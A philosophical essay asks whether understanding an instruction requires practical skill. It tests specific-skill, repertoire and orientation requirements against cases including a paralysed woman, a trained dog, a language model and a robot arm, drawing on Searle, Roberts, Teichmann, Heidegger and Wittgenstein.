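# Whether Machines Can Understand Instructions, and Whether Understanding Them Requires Practical Skill

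## The question and its terms

An instruction is something a speaker says or writes to get a hearer to do something, such as an order, a request or a step in a recipe. Philosophers have long asked what it takes to understand one. Some have answered that it takes practical skill, arguing that a hearer who had never handled anything could not really grasp what "put" or "lift" means. But people seem to understand many instructions that they could never carry out. The dispute now extends to machines, because people give instructions in ordinary language to computer programs and robots every day. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether programs that produce text understand what they read and write.

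Suppose someone says "put the red cup on the shelf" to five listeners. The first is an adult standing in the kitchen, who picks up the cup and puts it on the shelf. The second is a woman whose arms and legs are paralysed. She can't move the cup, but she can say which cup the speaker means, and she notices when a helper reaches for the blue one. The third is a dog whose owner has spent weeks rewarding it for carrying the red cup to the shelf whenever it hears these words. The fourth is a language model, a program that produces text, with no camera or body. It might reply with a good description of how to lift a cup. The fifth is a robot arm on the counter, with a camera and a control program that takes written instructions.

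Knowing what a speaker is asking for, being able to do it, and doing it because the speaker asked are three different things. The paralysed woman knows exactly what the speaker wants but can't do it. The dog can do it, but it is less clear whether it knows what the speaker is asking for. One way to find out would be to say "put the red cup on the floor" and see if the dog goes to the shelf anyway. Similarly, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a robotics thesis, describes how a plan can satisfy its specification while the robot pursues the wrong object. An arm that grips the blue cup perfectly and sets it on the shelf has the ability but fails to connect the words to the scene. The language model can't touch the cup, so whatever it knows about the request has to show in its text or its internal workings.

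Doing it because the speaker asked is the easiest of the three to overlook. If the adult in the kitchen never heard the request and put the cup on the shelf because she was tidying up, she hasn't followed the instruction. In *Non-Assertion Speech Acts* (2016), the linguist Mikhail Kissine describes a man whose in-laws drag him to the sink and force him to do the dishes. Kissine argues that this hardly counts as complying with a request to wash up, because the request itself must be at least part of what causes the washing. The dog and the robot arm pass this test, since the words cause them to act. Some philosophers also require the hearer to treat the request as a reason, and it is much harder to say whether a dog or a robot does that.

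### What kind of act an instruction is

Philosophers classify instructions as directives. In the standard definition, from John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), a directive is an attempt by the speaker to get the hearer to do something. The attempt may be modest, as in an invitation, or fierce, as when the speaker insists. Searle's examples include ordering, begging, permitting and advising. He also counts questions as directives, because someone who asks a question is trying to get the hearer to say something.

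Permission and advice fit this definition badly. A father can let his son watch a film while hoping that the boy will read a book instead, so he isn't trying to get him to watch it. For this reason, Mark Jary and Mikhail Kissine, in *When terminology matters* (2016), define a directive as an utterance that both parties plainly recognize as giving the hearer a reason to make something true. The reason need not be strong enough to settle what the hearer does. Defenders of the older view can reply, as Kissine himself notes, that even someone who tells a stranger "take the B train" commits himself to a weak preference that the stranger take it. Craige Roberts, in *Speech Acts in Discourse Context* (2018), instead defines a directive as a proposal that the hearer adopt an intention.

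The choice of definition affects which of the five hearers can receive directives. Under Searle's definition all five can, because a speaker can try to get a dog or a robot to do something. It is less obvious that a robot arm has reasons, or that it could adopt an intention someone proposed.

Every directive has a content and a force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three have the same content, that the door is shut, but they differ in force because the speaker asks whether it is shut, orders the hearer to shut it, or asserts that it is shut. Searle writes this as F(p), where F is the force and p is the content. Expressing the content alone doesn't ask, order or assert anything, and the philosopher Erik Stenius compared it to a chemical radical, a group of atoms that normally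 can't exist on its own.

A hearer can understand the content of an utterance but miss its force, or the reverse. When a host says "the red cup goes on the shelf" as a request, a guest who takes it as a remark about where the cup is kept has missed the force. A traveller who hears a guard shout in an unfamiliar language may be sure that the guard wants something done but have no idea what.

Accounts also differ on what the content of a directive is. For Stenius, it is a state of affairs, such as that the door is shut. For Searle, it is always that the hearer does some future action. If the paralysed woman gets her helper to move the cup, the cup is on the shelf, but she hasn't put it there, at least not in the plainest sense. A more recent approach in linguistics treats the content of an imperative as a property, roughly "being someone who puts the red cup on the shelf". A hearer who accepts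 the imperative adds that property to a kind of to-do list.

None of this depends on the grammatical form of the sentence. Speakers mostly use the imperative mood, the form of "shut the door", for directives. Roberts observes that all known languages have declarative, interrogative and imperative clauses, and that each goes with a typical kind of act. But the link is only a default. Jary and Kissine point out that "Tomorrow you are going to London" can be a direct order, though it has the form of a statement. "Get well soon" is in the imperative but expresses a good wish. And a person who says "I intend to shut the door" utters the words "shut the door" without telling anyone to do anything.

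Directives also differ from statements in what counts as a mistake. The classic illustration is from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If "butter" is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word.

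Searle named this difference direction of fit. The detective's list has a word-to-world direction of fit, because the words are supposed to match what happens. The shopping list has a world-to-word direction of fit, because the man is supposed to make what happens match the words. Searle's full formula for a directive is

! ↑ W (H does A)

where the exclamation mark stands for the attempt to get someone to act, the upward arrow for the world-to-word direction, W for the speaker's wanting it, and the bracket for the content, that hearer H does action A. A promise has the same arrow, but there the speaker is the one who is to act.

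According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Anscombe was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, by observing it and by intentionally doing it, although writers since Searle have often credited her with a theory about beliefs and desires. The notion of fit also has difficulties. Suppose one person predicts rain tomorrow, another wants it, and the day stays dry. Kissine (2007) objects in *Direction of Fit* that in both cases the world has failed to match a mind, and that it doesn't help much to add that the "responsibility" for the failure lies in different places. The idea still seems clear enough to use for cups and shopping lists.

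The same paper points out that a wish for a glass of water comes true however the water arrives, but a man who intends to lift his arm hasn't done what he intended if somebody else hoists it with a rope and pulley. Requests are like intentions in this respect, as the man at the sink shows. So an instruction's compliance conditions, meaning what would have to happen for it to count as carried out, can include how the cup gets somewhere as well as where it ends up.

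### The two machines

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text. Given the words so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program produces whole answers by choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. This training doesn't reliably yield a program that does what people ask, because a plausible continuation of a request may not fulfill it. In an exam paper, for instance, a request may be followed by three more requests.

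Developers therefore usually train the model further on requests paired with good responses, a step known as instruction tuning. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024) explain why this was necessary in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*. Without such tuning, the early model GPT-2 did poorly on the kind of written instructions that researchers give to human crowd workers. Models tuned on many different tasks could follow instructions for tasks outside the tuning data, and they did so better when the models were larger and the tasks more varied.

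The robot arm runs on a robot policy, a trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network takes in the current image and the instruction, outputs the next small movement or short run of movements, then takes in a new image and repeats. One kind of policy, the vision-language-action model, typically starts as a network already trained on pictures and text, which developers then train on recordings of robots at work.

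It is hard to see from outside how a neural network processes an instruction. Some older systems translated the words into a logical formula. In a card game example from Lou and colleagues, "Move any top card to an empty free cell" became a formula about cards and free cells that a person could read and check. Inside a neural network there are only long lists of numbers, which change with every input, and researchers have developed tools for studying them.

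Researchers feed a network many sentences, some orders and some reports, and record its internal activity. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity alone which kind of sentence went in. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it.

Patching tests whether a network uses a particular piece of its internal activity. Researchers run the network once on "put the red cup on the shelf" and once on "put the blue cup on the shelf", then copy a piece of internal activity from the blue run into the red run. If the output switches from the red cup to the blue one, that piece of activity affects what the network does.

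### Know-how and three claims about skill

Philosophers distinguish knowing-that, such as knowing that Turin is in Italy, from know-how, such as knowing how to make a pie. *Knowledge How*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and correctly tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it and so knows a truth about how to swim, but he might still drown if someone threw him in the pool. Gilbert Ryle, who made the distinction famous in the 1940s, held that know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that it is a kind of knowing-that, and many of them add that the pupil lacks this knowledge in the practical form that swimming requires. Know-how isn't quite the same as ability. A swimmer with sudden memory loss may be as fit to swim as she was yesterday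 but no longer know how. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can know how to do a thing while being unable to do it.

The claim that understanding an instruction takes skill comes in at least three strengths. The strongest is the specific-skill requirement, that the hearer must be able to do what the speaker asks. On this view, someone who can't swim doesn't fully understand "swim to the boat". The repertoire requirement is weaker: the hearer must have some practised abilities that could be combined to do the task. Someone who has never built a wardrobe would meet this requirement for "build a wardrobe" if she can turn a screw and line up two boards. The weakest is the orientation requirement, that the hearer must already be engaged in purposeful activity that the instruction can affect. Each requirement is proposed as necessary for understanding, but a hearer could meet all three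 and still not understand.

For "put the red cup on the shelf", they sort the hearers like this:

| Hearer | Specific-skill | Repertoire | Orientation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | passes | passes | passes |
| Paralysed adult | excluded | depends | passes |
| Trained dog | passes | passes | passes |
| Language model | excluded | excluded | disputed |
| Robot arm | passes | passes | disputed |

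The results would change with the instruction. "Translate this sentence into French" is well within the language model's abilities and beyond the dog's.

Whether the paralysed woman meets the repertoire requirement depends on what counts as a practised ability. If she spent thirty years putting cups on shelves before an accident, one might say that she still has the know-how and has lost only the use of her arms. If she has been paralysed from birth, the case that she meets the requirement has to rest on other things she does, such as directing a helper. Carlotta Pavese makes a related proposal about know-how, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. She compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task down into the smallest steps that the system can already execute. The repertoire requirement applies a similar idea to understanding a request,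 and whether the idea holds there is a further question.

The language model fails the repertoire requirement here because it has only practised producing text, which can't put a cup on a shelf unless someone or something else acts on it. If its output is connected to the robot arm, the model may meet the requirement.

Under the orientation requirement, the machines are the doubtful cases. The dog wants its reward and the paralysed woman has a kitchen to run, so the request bears on something each of them already cares about. The two camps disagree in large part about whether producing text is a purposeful activity or only looks like one to the people who use the program. The robot arm can do exactly what the speaker asks, so it meets the most demanding of the three requirements, but it has nothing under way between commands, so it may fail the least demanding one. Each stronger claim therefore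 implies the weaker ones only if being able to do something already involves having purposes of one's own.

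## What it takes to understand an instruction

Someone who understands "the soup is off the stove" knows what would make the sentence true, even if she doesn't know whether it is. Philosophers call this knowing the sentence's truth conditions. Instructions such as "take the soup off the stove" aren't true or false, but a hearer can carry them out or fail to. This suggests a parallel account, in which understanding an instruction means knowing its compliance conditions, or what would count as carrying it out. Andreas Dorschel (1989), in *What is it to Understand a Directive Speech Act?*, associates this approach with Searle and the philosopher Daniel Vanderveken, though he argues that the parallel is defective. If the account is right, a hearer needs no practical skill to understand an instruction, apart from whatever skill it takes to know what the words mean.

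### One instruction in full

Suppose Ana says to Ben, "When the soup boils, take it off the stove."

Suppose a woman asks Ben to move the pan of soup to the counter when it boils. He complies if he waits for the soup to boil and then moves the pan there because she asked him to. It doesn't matter which hand he uses or whether he grumbles. He fails if he moves the pan while the soup is lukewarm, lets the soup boil over, or moves the rice instead.

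If the power goes out and the soup never boils, Ben has neither followed Ana's instruction nor failed to follow it. In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) discuss a similar case, in which someone bets five dollars on the Republicans on condition that Carter is the Democratic candidate. If Carter isn't the candidate, nobody wins or loses the bet. Likewise, Ana's instruction doesn't require Ben to do anything until the soup boils. If he took her to mean "make sure the soup is never both boiling and on the stove", he would think he had carried out her instruction by doing nothing during the power cut.

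Ben can also do the right thing by accident. Suppose he has earphones in and never hears Ana, but he moves the soup just as it boils because he wants the burner for coffee. The result is exactly what she asked for. But Kissine reports in *Sentences, utterances, and speech acts* that, on the usual account, a speaker who issues a directive expresses the wish that the hearer act with the directive as a reason. Ben hasn't complied by that standard, because Ana's request wasn't a reason for what he did.

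Someone can also follow an instruction by a less obvious accident. Suppose Ana asks Ben to move the pan when the soup boils, but Ben is new to English and thinks "boils" means "beeps". The oven timer beeps just as the soup comes to the boil, and he moves the pan. This time he does what Ana asked because she asked, but he has misunderstood her. One success is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since Ben's mistake would show only on an evening when the timer beeped before or after the soup boiled.

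### Understanding, obeying and being able

Searle and Vanderveken separate understanding an order from obeying it. When a speaker gives an order without any defect, the hearer understands it. Obeying it is a further effect, which they call perlocutionary, and no convention of language can guarantee it. Saying "I hereby order you to leave" can give the order, but saying "I hereby persuade you" can't persuade anyone.

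They say little about understanding itself. They mention that the hearer must be awake, share a language with the speaker and pay attention, and then assume that these conditions are met. They class the hearer's ability to carry out an order or request as what they call a preparatory condition, meaning that the speaker takes it for granted and the speech act is defective without it. So if Ben can't reach the stove, the defect is in Ana's order, not in his understanding of it.

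Knowing a sentence's compliance conditions, or what would count as carrying it out, is still not enough to understand it. One of Kissine's examples is "Hit me, and I'll hit you back." A hearer who knows exactly what would count as hitting the speaker, but takes this as a request, has missed a threat. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, imagines someone asking what a landlady's demands are and getting the answer "Pay your rent by Monday." The person who answers is reporting a demand, not making one. A hearer has to work out from the situation who is telling whom to do what, if anyone is. Searle and Vanderveken can accept most of this, because they too count force as part of meaning.

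### The to-do list

According to Charlow's *Restricting and embedding imperatives*, the linguist Paul Portner holds that an imperative adds what the speaker commands to the addressee's "To-Do List". Charlow thinks this works for plain commands but not for conditional ones, such as "If the temperature drops, shut the window!" It would be wrong to put "shut the window" on the list while the room is still warm.

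Roberts has a more elaborate version that allows for conditions. She treats conversation as a game with a scoreboard. The scoreboard records what the participants treat as true, which questions they are trying to answer, and what goals each of them publicly has. She suggests modelling a goal as a pair ⟨c, t⟩, where c is the circumstances in which it applies and t is the property that the person is to realize in them. If Ben accepts Ana's instruction, his goals now include

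⟨the soup is boiling, being someone who takes it off the stove⟩

and he adjusts his plans to fit. The goal comes off the scoreboard when he has achieved it, or when it turns out that he can't in practice achieve it. Goals also have priorities, so if the curtains catch fire he can leave the soup.

Roberts connects this with the nature of intentions. Ben can believe that the soup will come off the stove, or want it to, but he can intend only his own actions. She quotes Charlow: "Imperatives tell agents how to plan, rather than what to believe." She still takes the content of an imperative to be something very like compliance conditions, which she calls realization conditions, but her account differs from the standard one over what the hearer does with that content. On the standard view, Ben understands the instruction if he knows which outcomes would count as compliance. For Roberts, players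 of the game have to grasp the effects of each move, so he must also know how accepting the instruction would affect his plans.

In one of her examples, a leader tells a group, "Keep together. Either everybody stay or everybody leave!" Both sentences would be satisfied if everyone stayed or if everyone left. But the leader first sets a goal and then offers two ways to reach it, and a hearer who only sorted outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable would miss how the two sentences are related.

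### Schiller on directing and asserting

Both accounts treat orders and statements as separate kinds of act, but Schiller, in *Directing Thought*, argues that asserting something is itself a way of directing someone. He starts from Bertrand Russell's 1940 remark that all adult speech is imperative in intention and that a mere statement should begin with "know that". Schiller doesn't defend the remark literally.

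1. The speaker's intentions make an utterance the kind of speech act it is.
2. In a directive, the speaker intends the hearer to do something, partly because the hearer sees a reason for doing it. "Doing something" means responding to practical reasons, which concern what would serve one's ends, as opposed to evidence that something is true.
3. In an assertion, the speaker intends the hearer to accept something for the purposes of the conversation. It then joins the common ground, the information that the participants treat as true.
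4. Accepting something for the purposes of a conversation is a response to practical reasons.
5. So whoever asserts something intends the hearer to do something, in the sense of premise 2, and every assertion is a directive.

Without the restriction in premise 2, any mental process would count as doing something, and the conclusion that asserting is directing would be trivial. Premises 3 and 4 are easier to dispute. Paul Grice and many others have held that a speaker who asserts something aims to produce a belief, and belief responds to evidence. If they are right, the argument fails.

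Schiller's main support is an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. At a party, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man is drinking Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because that would only hold up the conversation. For this practical reason, he accepts that the man is drinking a martini without believing it. Schiller adds a case in which someone complains that his colleagues disrespect him. The listener privately thinks the speaker is being dramatic but asks for details out of pity, and Schiller counts the assertion as a success.

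The martini example is weaker than it looks, because Alice only took the drink for granted. She was telling Bob that the man is a philosopher, and Bob does come to believe that. Schiller concedes the point, but replies that conveying beliefs isn't what keeps a conversation going. He compares speakers to a crew rowing through dangerous water. Each rower needs the others to row as if there is debris on the right, whatever they privately believe. He also allows that his account may cover only conversations that are joint inquiries, and that the conclusion may just be a reason to reject Stalnaker's theory of assertion. Anyone not already committed to that theory could reasonably reject it for this reason.

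If Schiller is right, any hearer who understands statements must also be able to take directions, because accepting a statement would itself be taking a direction. But accepting a statement involves little action. To accept that the man has a martini, Bob needs purposes that the conversation serves, but he doesn't need hands. So the argument gives some support to the orientation requirement and none to the stronger ones.

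### Learners and refusers

The way children learn what instructions mean suggests a stronger link between understanding and action. According to Teichmann (2020), in *Meaning, Understanding and Action*, a child counts as understanding "Pass the butter" when she responds appropriately, by passing the butter, often enough. He compares this to playing the piano, which a child can do when she gets things right enough, often enough. Like Wittgenstein, he thinks of teaching a language as training. Training in most words produces correct uses of those words, but training in imperatives also has to produce the requested acts.

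Teichmann also argues that this training instils inclinations as well as abilities. A good speller can misspell a word on purpose and still be a good speller, but someone who takes another person's wallet on purpose isn't honest, even if he was able to leave it alone. Teichmann's main example is "You have to", a relative of the imperative that comes with a reason, as "You have to move your king" comes with "It's in check". Adults who teach a child these words want her to move the king, not just to be able to. He thinks even arithmetic is a bit like this, since it is hard to imagine a child who can add whenever he wants to but can't be relied on to want to.

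Adults, however, often understand an order and refuse it. Teichmann handles this with a default presumption, modelled on Elizabeth Anscombe's account of debts. If a customer orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them, the customer owes the grocer money unless something defeats the claim, such as half the potatoes being rotten or the two of them acting in a film. Similarly, a normal adult understands familiar words unless something, such as a stroke, shows otherwise. So when he doesn't comply, other people attribute it to his will. He may also show that he understood by admitting the breach when caught, saying what he was supposed to do, or complaining when others break the same rule.

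A two-year-old who hears "come here", laughs and runs the other way seems to have understood. But if she ran every time, it would be hard to tell her from a child who thought "come here" was the start of a chase. Her disobedience shows understanding only because she sometimes comes, or expects other people to. Teichmann makes a related point about whole communities. If people generally met "You should apologise" with indifference, the words would become what Wittgenstein called a wheel that turns though nothing else moves with it. One person's refusal makes sense because most people usually comply.

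It is less clear that understanding requires the inclination. Teichmann himself says that a habitually dishonest adult understands what a promise is, although he hasn't learned what society was trying to teach him. That seems to make the inclination an aim of the teaching, not part of understanding. The other accounts can describe someone who refuses an order without a presumption of competence. For Searle and Vanderveken, he understands the order, and the speaker fails to produce the further effect. Roberts keeps rejected moves on the scoreboard because people go on talking about them, and someone who refuses has to know what he is turning down.

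### Four harder cases

A gymnastics coach with ruined knees may no longer be able to do a somersault. If someone orders him to do one, the order is defective because he can't, but on the standard view he understands it. On Roberts's account, the goal has no place in his own plans, though he can still say what a pupil should plan to do. Teichmann can point out that the coach learned by doing and that nothing has defeated the presumption that he understands. Teichmann can also accept that a coach who never managed a somersault understands the order, as long as the coach has responded properly to plenty of other instructions.

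A woman paralysed from birth is a harder case for Teichmann. She has never passed anyone the butter, though she has answered and looked when told to, and she tells helpers what to do. He suggests that a learner might also need to be able to use imperatives herself, and she can. But he says that a learner shows she understands an imperative by doing the act it mentions, and this woman has never done that for "pass". He would have to let her show that she understands the word by how she directs and corrects a helper. Roberts's account fits her better, because when someone asks her for the butter, she can adopt the goal of getting it to them and plan to have a helper pass it.

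Impossible orders are a problem for the standard view that understanding an order consists in knowing what would count as complying with it. Searle and Vanderveken give the example "Disobey this order!", which nobody can obey without disobeying it. A hearer who laughs has understood it and knows that nothing would count as complying. Nothing would count as complying with "Draw a round square" either, yet that is a different order. So understanding can't consist only in knowing what would count. The hearer also has to grasp how the words rule every outcome out. Contradictory statements raise the same problem for truth conditions. Other orders are impossible only in practice. If someone tells Ben to be in Turin by noon, he may have to look up the trains before he finds out that he can't. In that case, he has to understand the order and begin planning before he can give up on it.

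Imagine a judge who watches films of people cooking and can always tell whether the cook complied with a given instruction. But when someone gives her an instruction, she does nothing, and she has no idea how anyone would carry it out. On the standard view, she understands instructions perfectly. On Roberts's account, she is missing something essential, because no instruction ever bears on a plan of hers. Teichmann would say that a child like this hadn't learned what imperatives mean. She does seem to know what the speaker wanted from the cook, but it is doubtful that she understands what it is for someone to tell her to do something. A program that only labelled videos "done" or "not done" would be in the same position.

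### Marks of understanding

These cases separate several abilities that usually go together. With Ana's instruction about the soup, they would be:

- **Recognizing compliance:** seeing whether someone else has done what Ana asked.
- **Choosing means:** working out how to do it, for instance by finding a cloth for the hot handle.
- **Noticing ambiguity or impossibility:** asking which of two soups she means, or pointing out that the gas is off.
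- **Carrying it out:** moving the pan when the soup boils.
- **Explaining:** saying what she wants and why some other act wouldn't do.

The refuser has all five abilities and chooses not to use one of them, so his case doesn't favour any of the three skill requirements. The coach's case counts against the specific-skill requirement, because he can't carry out the order to somersault but has the other four abilities. It fits the repertoire requirement, since he has a lifetime of practised movements. A defender of the specific-skill requirement might say that it is enough to have had the skill once, but this reply fails for impossible orders, such as an order to draw a round square, because nobody has ever been able to carry them out.

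The woman paralysed from birth also counts against the specific-skill requirement. She meets the repertoire requirement only if looking, answering and directing a helper are the right sort of practised abilities, which would make the requirement easy to meet. Otherwise, she is a counterexample to it. She meets the orientation requirement because she has purposes of her own that a request can affect.

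Only the judge's case gives a reason to think that understanding an instruction requires anything practical. She can tell whether an instruction has been followed, but she can't choose how to follow one, and nothing she hears affects what she does. If that is why her understanding seems incomplete, her case supports the orientation requirement. It would also support the repertoire requirement if choosing how to follow an instruction required practised abilities of the relevant kind, but the paralysed woman plans well with movements that only her helper can make.

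## Heidegger and Wittgenstein on how signs come to direct action

The judge who watches films of people cooking can tell whether they followed an instruction, but no instruction ever affects what she does. Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) and Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) give reasons to think she is missing something basic. Both philosophers examine simple signs, such as an arrow on a car or a one-word call on a building site, and ask what has to be in place before anyone can act on them.

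### The arrow on the car

According to Heidegger, people mostly meet things by using them. A carpenter picks up a hammer and hammers, without first noticing an object of a certain weight and shape and working out that it would drive nails. Heidegger calls things used this way "equipment." Equipment is for something, but usually only together with other things, as a hammer is with nails and boards. Heidegger traces a chain of purposes in which the hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening, and fastening is for keeping out bad weather. The chain ends with people having shelter, which isn't a tool for anything further.

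Heidegger calls the kind of seeing that guides this use "circumspection". The German word, *Umsicht*, ordinarily suggests looking around before deciding what to do. Heidegger's translators note that its prefix can mean both "around" and "in order to". A cook who reaches for a cloth because the pan handle is hot, without stopping to think about it, is using circumspection in this sense.

People rarely notice equipment while it works. But if the head flies off a carpenter's hammer, she suddenly notices the hammer, the half-finished roof and the job she can't complete. Heidegger describes signs as equipment that people make to have a similar effect, bringing a whole situation to someone's attention. His examples include signposts, boundary stones and the ball that warns sailors of a storm.

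Heidegger's main example, in section 17 of *Being and Time*, is a movable red arrow on some cars of the time, an ancestor of the turn signal. The driver sets it to show which way the car will turn at a junction. It is useful to the driver, but more useful to people outside the car. The fitting response to the arrow is to give way or stand still. Someone who just stares at it and identifies it as a pointing device, or looks at whatever lies where it points, hasn't really grasped it.

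Signs can direct action because people are always already heading somewhere. Heidegger calls the kind of being that people have "Dasein", and says it is always "on its way", with standing and waiting only as limiting cases. A pedestrian crossing the road has a direction before she sees the car's arrow. The arrow matters to her because the car is about to cross her path. It orients her, so that she now sees the car, the kerb and the gap in the traffic in terms of getting across.

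The driver uses the arrow to show where he is going, and other people respond to it because of the traffic rules and because they don't want to be hit. The arrow isn't strictly an instruction, so the example is about how signs direct action in general, whether or not anyone is giving an order.

Heidegger also discusses a sign that nobody makes, the south wind, which a farmer takes to mean rain. In his view, the wind is something to reckon with in farming from the start, and the farmer doesn't first notice moving air and then add a meaning to it. Heidegger grants that the farmer must have come across the wind before taking it as a sign, but suggests that at that stage it may have been like a tool the farmer didn't yet know how to use. This is less convincing than the arrow, because a visitor from the city can feel the wind on her face without any idea that it could be of use to anyone.

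### The builders and the signpost

Wittgenstein imagines a language with only four words. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings him that kind of stone. Children learn this language by training, not by explanation. Adults bring them up to do these jobs, to use the words as they work, and to react correctly when others use them.

In part of the training, a teacher points to a slab and says "slab". This may link the word to the thing, so that a picture of a slab comes into the child's mind whenever she hears the word. But the picture doesn't determine what she does, since she could have it and do nothing, or hide the slab, or sit on it. Wittgenstein says that the same pointing, combined with different training, would have produced a quite different understanding. He compares it to connecting a rod and a lever to make a brake. The lever is a brake lever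 only when the rest of the mechanism is in place, and without that mechanism it isn't even a lever.

The signpost raises the same problem for adults. It doesn't show a walker whether to stay on the road beyond it, take the footpath or go across the fields. Nothing on it even indicates that she should go where the finger points and not the opposite way. A row of signposts or a chalk line on the ground wouldn't help, because she could ask the same questions about those.

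For more than fifty years, English editions of *Philosophical Investigations* had Wittgenstein conclude here that the signpost does after all leave "no room for doubt". Peter Hacker and Joachim Schulte corrected this in their 2009 edition. In one typescript, Wittgenstein had crossed out the first letter of the German word *keinen* ("no"), which makes the sentence mean that the signpost does leave room for doubt. He then adds that sometimes it does and sometimes it doesn't, and that this is an empirical matter, not a philosophical one. He considers a signpost to be in order if it normally serves its purpose.

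For Wittgenstein, a signpost directs a walker partly because other people have trained her to react to it. But he says this training only explains how she came to go by signposts. She can go by one only if people regularly use signposts, as a custom. Similarly, he claims that there couldn't have been just one occasion in history on which somebody gave or understood an order. These remarks belong to a longer argument about rules, which Saul Kripke later developed into a well-known paradox.

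### The gap between an order and its execution

In section 431 of the *Investigations*, an imagined speaker says that an order is only sounds or ink marks, so there is a gulf between the order and its execution that an act of understanding has to fill. Wittgenstein takes the worry seriously but distrusts the solution.

Wittgenstein imagines wanting someone to raise his arm. To make the order clear, he raises his own. But the other person might think he is watching an exercise or a greeting, so Wittgenstein points from himself to the other person and makes encouraging gestures. Now, he writes, it looks as if the order is beginning to stammer. The other person has to know how to take each new gesture, too. A picture of a raised arm in the other person's mind wouldn't be any better, since he would also have to know what to do with the picture.

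Wittgenstein suggests that signs seem dead only when people consider them apart from their use. An arrow drawn on paper points "only in the application that a living being makes of it". He adds that this pointing isn't a magic trick that only a soul can perform. Elsewhere he describes a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples", looks up "red" on a colour chart and counts out the fruit. When someone asks how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "five", Wittgenstein replies that he assumes the man acts as described, and that explanations end somewhere.

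### The argument they share

Neither philosopher sets out his reasoning in steps, and they stress different things. For Heidegger, what matters most is that each person is already under way. Wittgenstein puts more weight on training and on what a community regularly does. But their examples suggest a common argument:

1. A sign taken by itself, whether it is a shape, a sound or a gesture, fits many different responses.
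2. Adding more signs doesn't settle which response is right, because each of them also fits many responses.
3. What settles it is the part that the sign plays in some activity, such as driving, building or walking to the next village.
4. So to understand a sign as directing action, a hearer has to grasp what difference it makes to someone engaged in an activity.
5. Only someone who is already engaged in purposeful activity can grasp that difference.
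6. So a sign can direct a hearer, and the hearer can understand it as doing so, only if the hearer is already engaged in purposeful activity.

The signpost and the raised arm support the first two premises, and both philosophers would accept the third. The fifth premise is closest to Heidegger's view, and the conclusion depends on it. Without it, the argument shows only that somebody has to be engaged in an activity for the sign to have a use, not that everyone who understands the sign is engaged in one. Chess moves exist only because people play chess, but someone who has never played can learn to follow a game.

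The obvious reason to accept the fifth premise is that a sign has nothing to change if the hearer has nothing under way. This shows that a sign can't direct such a hearer, but it leaves open whether she could still know what it would be like for a sign to direct somebody, which is the question the judge raises.

This argument supports the orientation requirement but not the specific-skill requirement. A pedestrian who can't drive, or who needs a helper to stop her wheelchair, can still respond appropriately to the arrow on a car.

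The example of the builders doesn't support a stronger claim. The assistant learns what "slab" means by learning to fetch slabs, but he would still understand the word with a broken arm, just as the coach with ruined knees still understands an order to do a somersault. Nor does Wittgenstein state the repertoire requirement when he says that to understand a language is to master a technique, because he means the technique of using the language. That technique amounts to little more than carrying stones only in a language like the builders', which has four words.

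Being engaged in activity isn't enough for understanding either. Heidegger mentions a man who ties a knot in his handkerchief to remind himself of something. If he forgets what the knot was for, it is still a sign, but now it just bothers him. He is busy with plenty of things and knows he is supposed to do something, but he doesn't know what.

### Signs for other people's activities

People understand many signs from activities they have never taken part in. Someone who has never been to sea can learn that a ball hoisted at the harbour warns of a storm. A historian can read the drill manual of an army that no longer exists. If the fifth premise means that a hearer must be engaged in the same activity as the people who use the sign, these cases refute it. A defender should say that the hearer need only be engaged in some purposeful activity. Someone who has never been to sea but has called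 off trips because of the weather can work out from that experience what the ball means to a sailor.

Lars Hertzberg (2007), in *How Do Sentences Do It?*, offers a different reply. He distinguishes the person a speaker addresses from bystanders, who only try to work out what the speaker means. If a store manager tells a worker, "The new refrigerators will be arriving tomorrow," the worker should clear a space. If the gangster Tony Soprano says the same sentence to one of his men, it may be part of planning a robbery. FBI agents who tap the call have to figure out what the sentence would mean to the man at the other end. They may know more about the situation than he does, but he is in it, and his job is to respond rather than to decide what the words mean. Hertzberg therefore considers the bystander's understanding secondary.

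Secondary understanding is still understanding, however. Hertzberg thinks bystanders have an important role, because without them a disagreement about what someone meant would be only a clash of wills. His argument makes it plausible that bystanders would have nothing to understand if nobody ever responded to what others said, but it doesn't show that every bystander must sometimes respond. The example of the FBI agents doesn't settle this, because they regularly take orders from their own superiors. Testing it would require a hearer who was a bystander to every instruction. No real person is like that, but a program that only labelled videos might be.

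### What counts as grasping the arrow

Heidegger's claim about the arrow may also be true only by definition. If "grasping" the arrow means giving way or standing still, then people who only look at it don't grasp it. But a police officer sitting at a café window might see a car with its arrow pointing left turn right and hit a cyclist. She didn't give way to anything, but she could tell a court what the arrow indicated, so it would be odd to say that she hadn't grasped it.

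The best reply is that the people in Heidegger's examples make an ordinary mistake. The man who follows the arrow with his eyes and finds a bakery may think the driver is showing him the bakery, and he will be surprised when the car turns in front of him. We don't need a special definition of grasping to see that he has missed what the arrow is for. This reply supports the fourth premise, that a hearer has to see what difference the sign makes to people with somewhere to go. It doesn't support the fifth, because the officer hasn't missed what the arrow is for.

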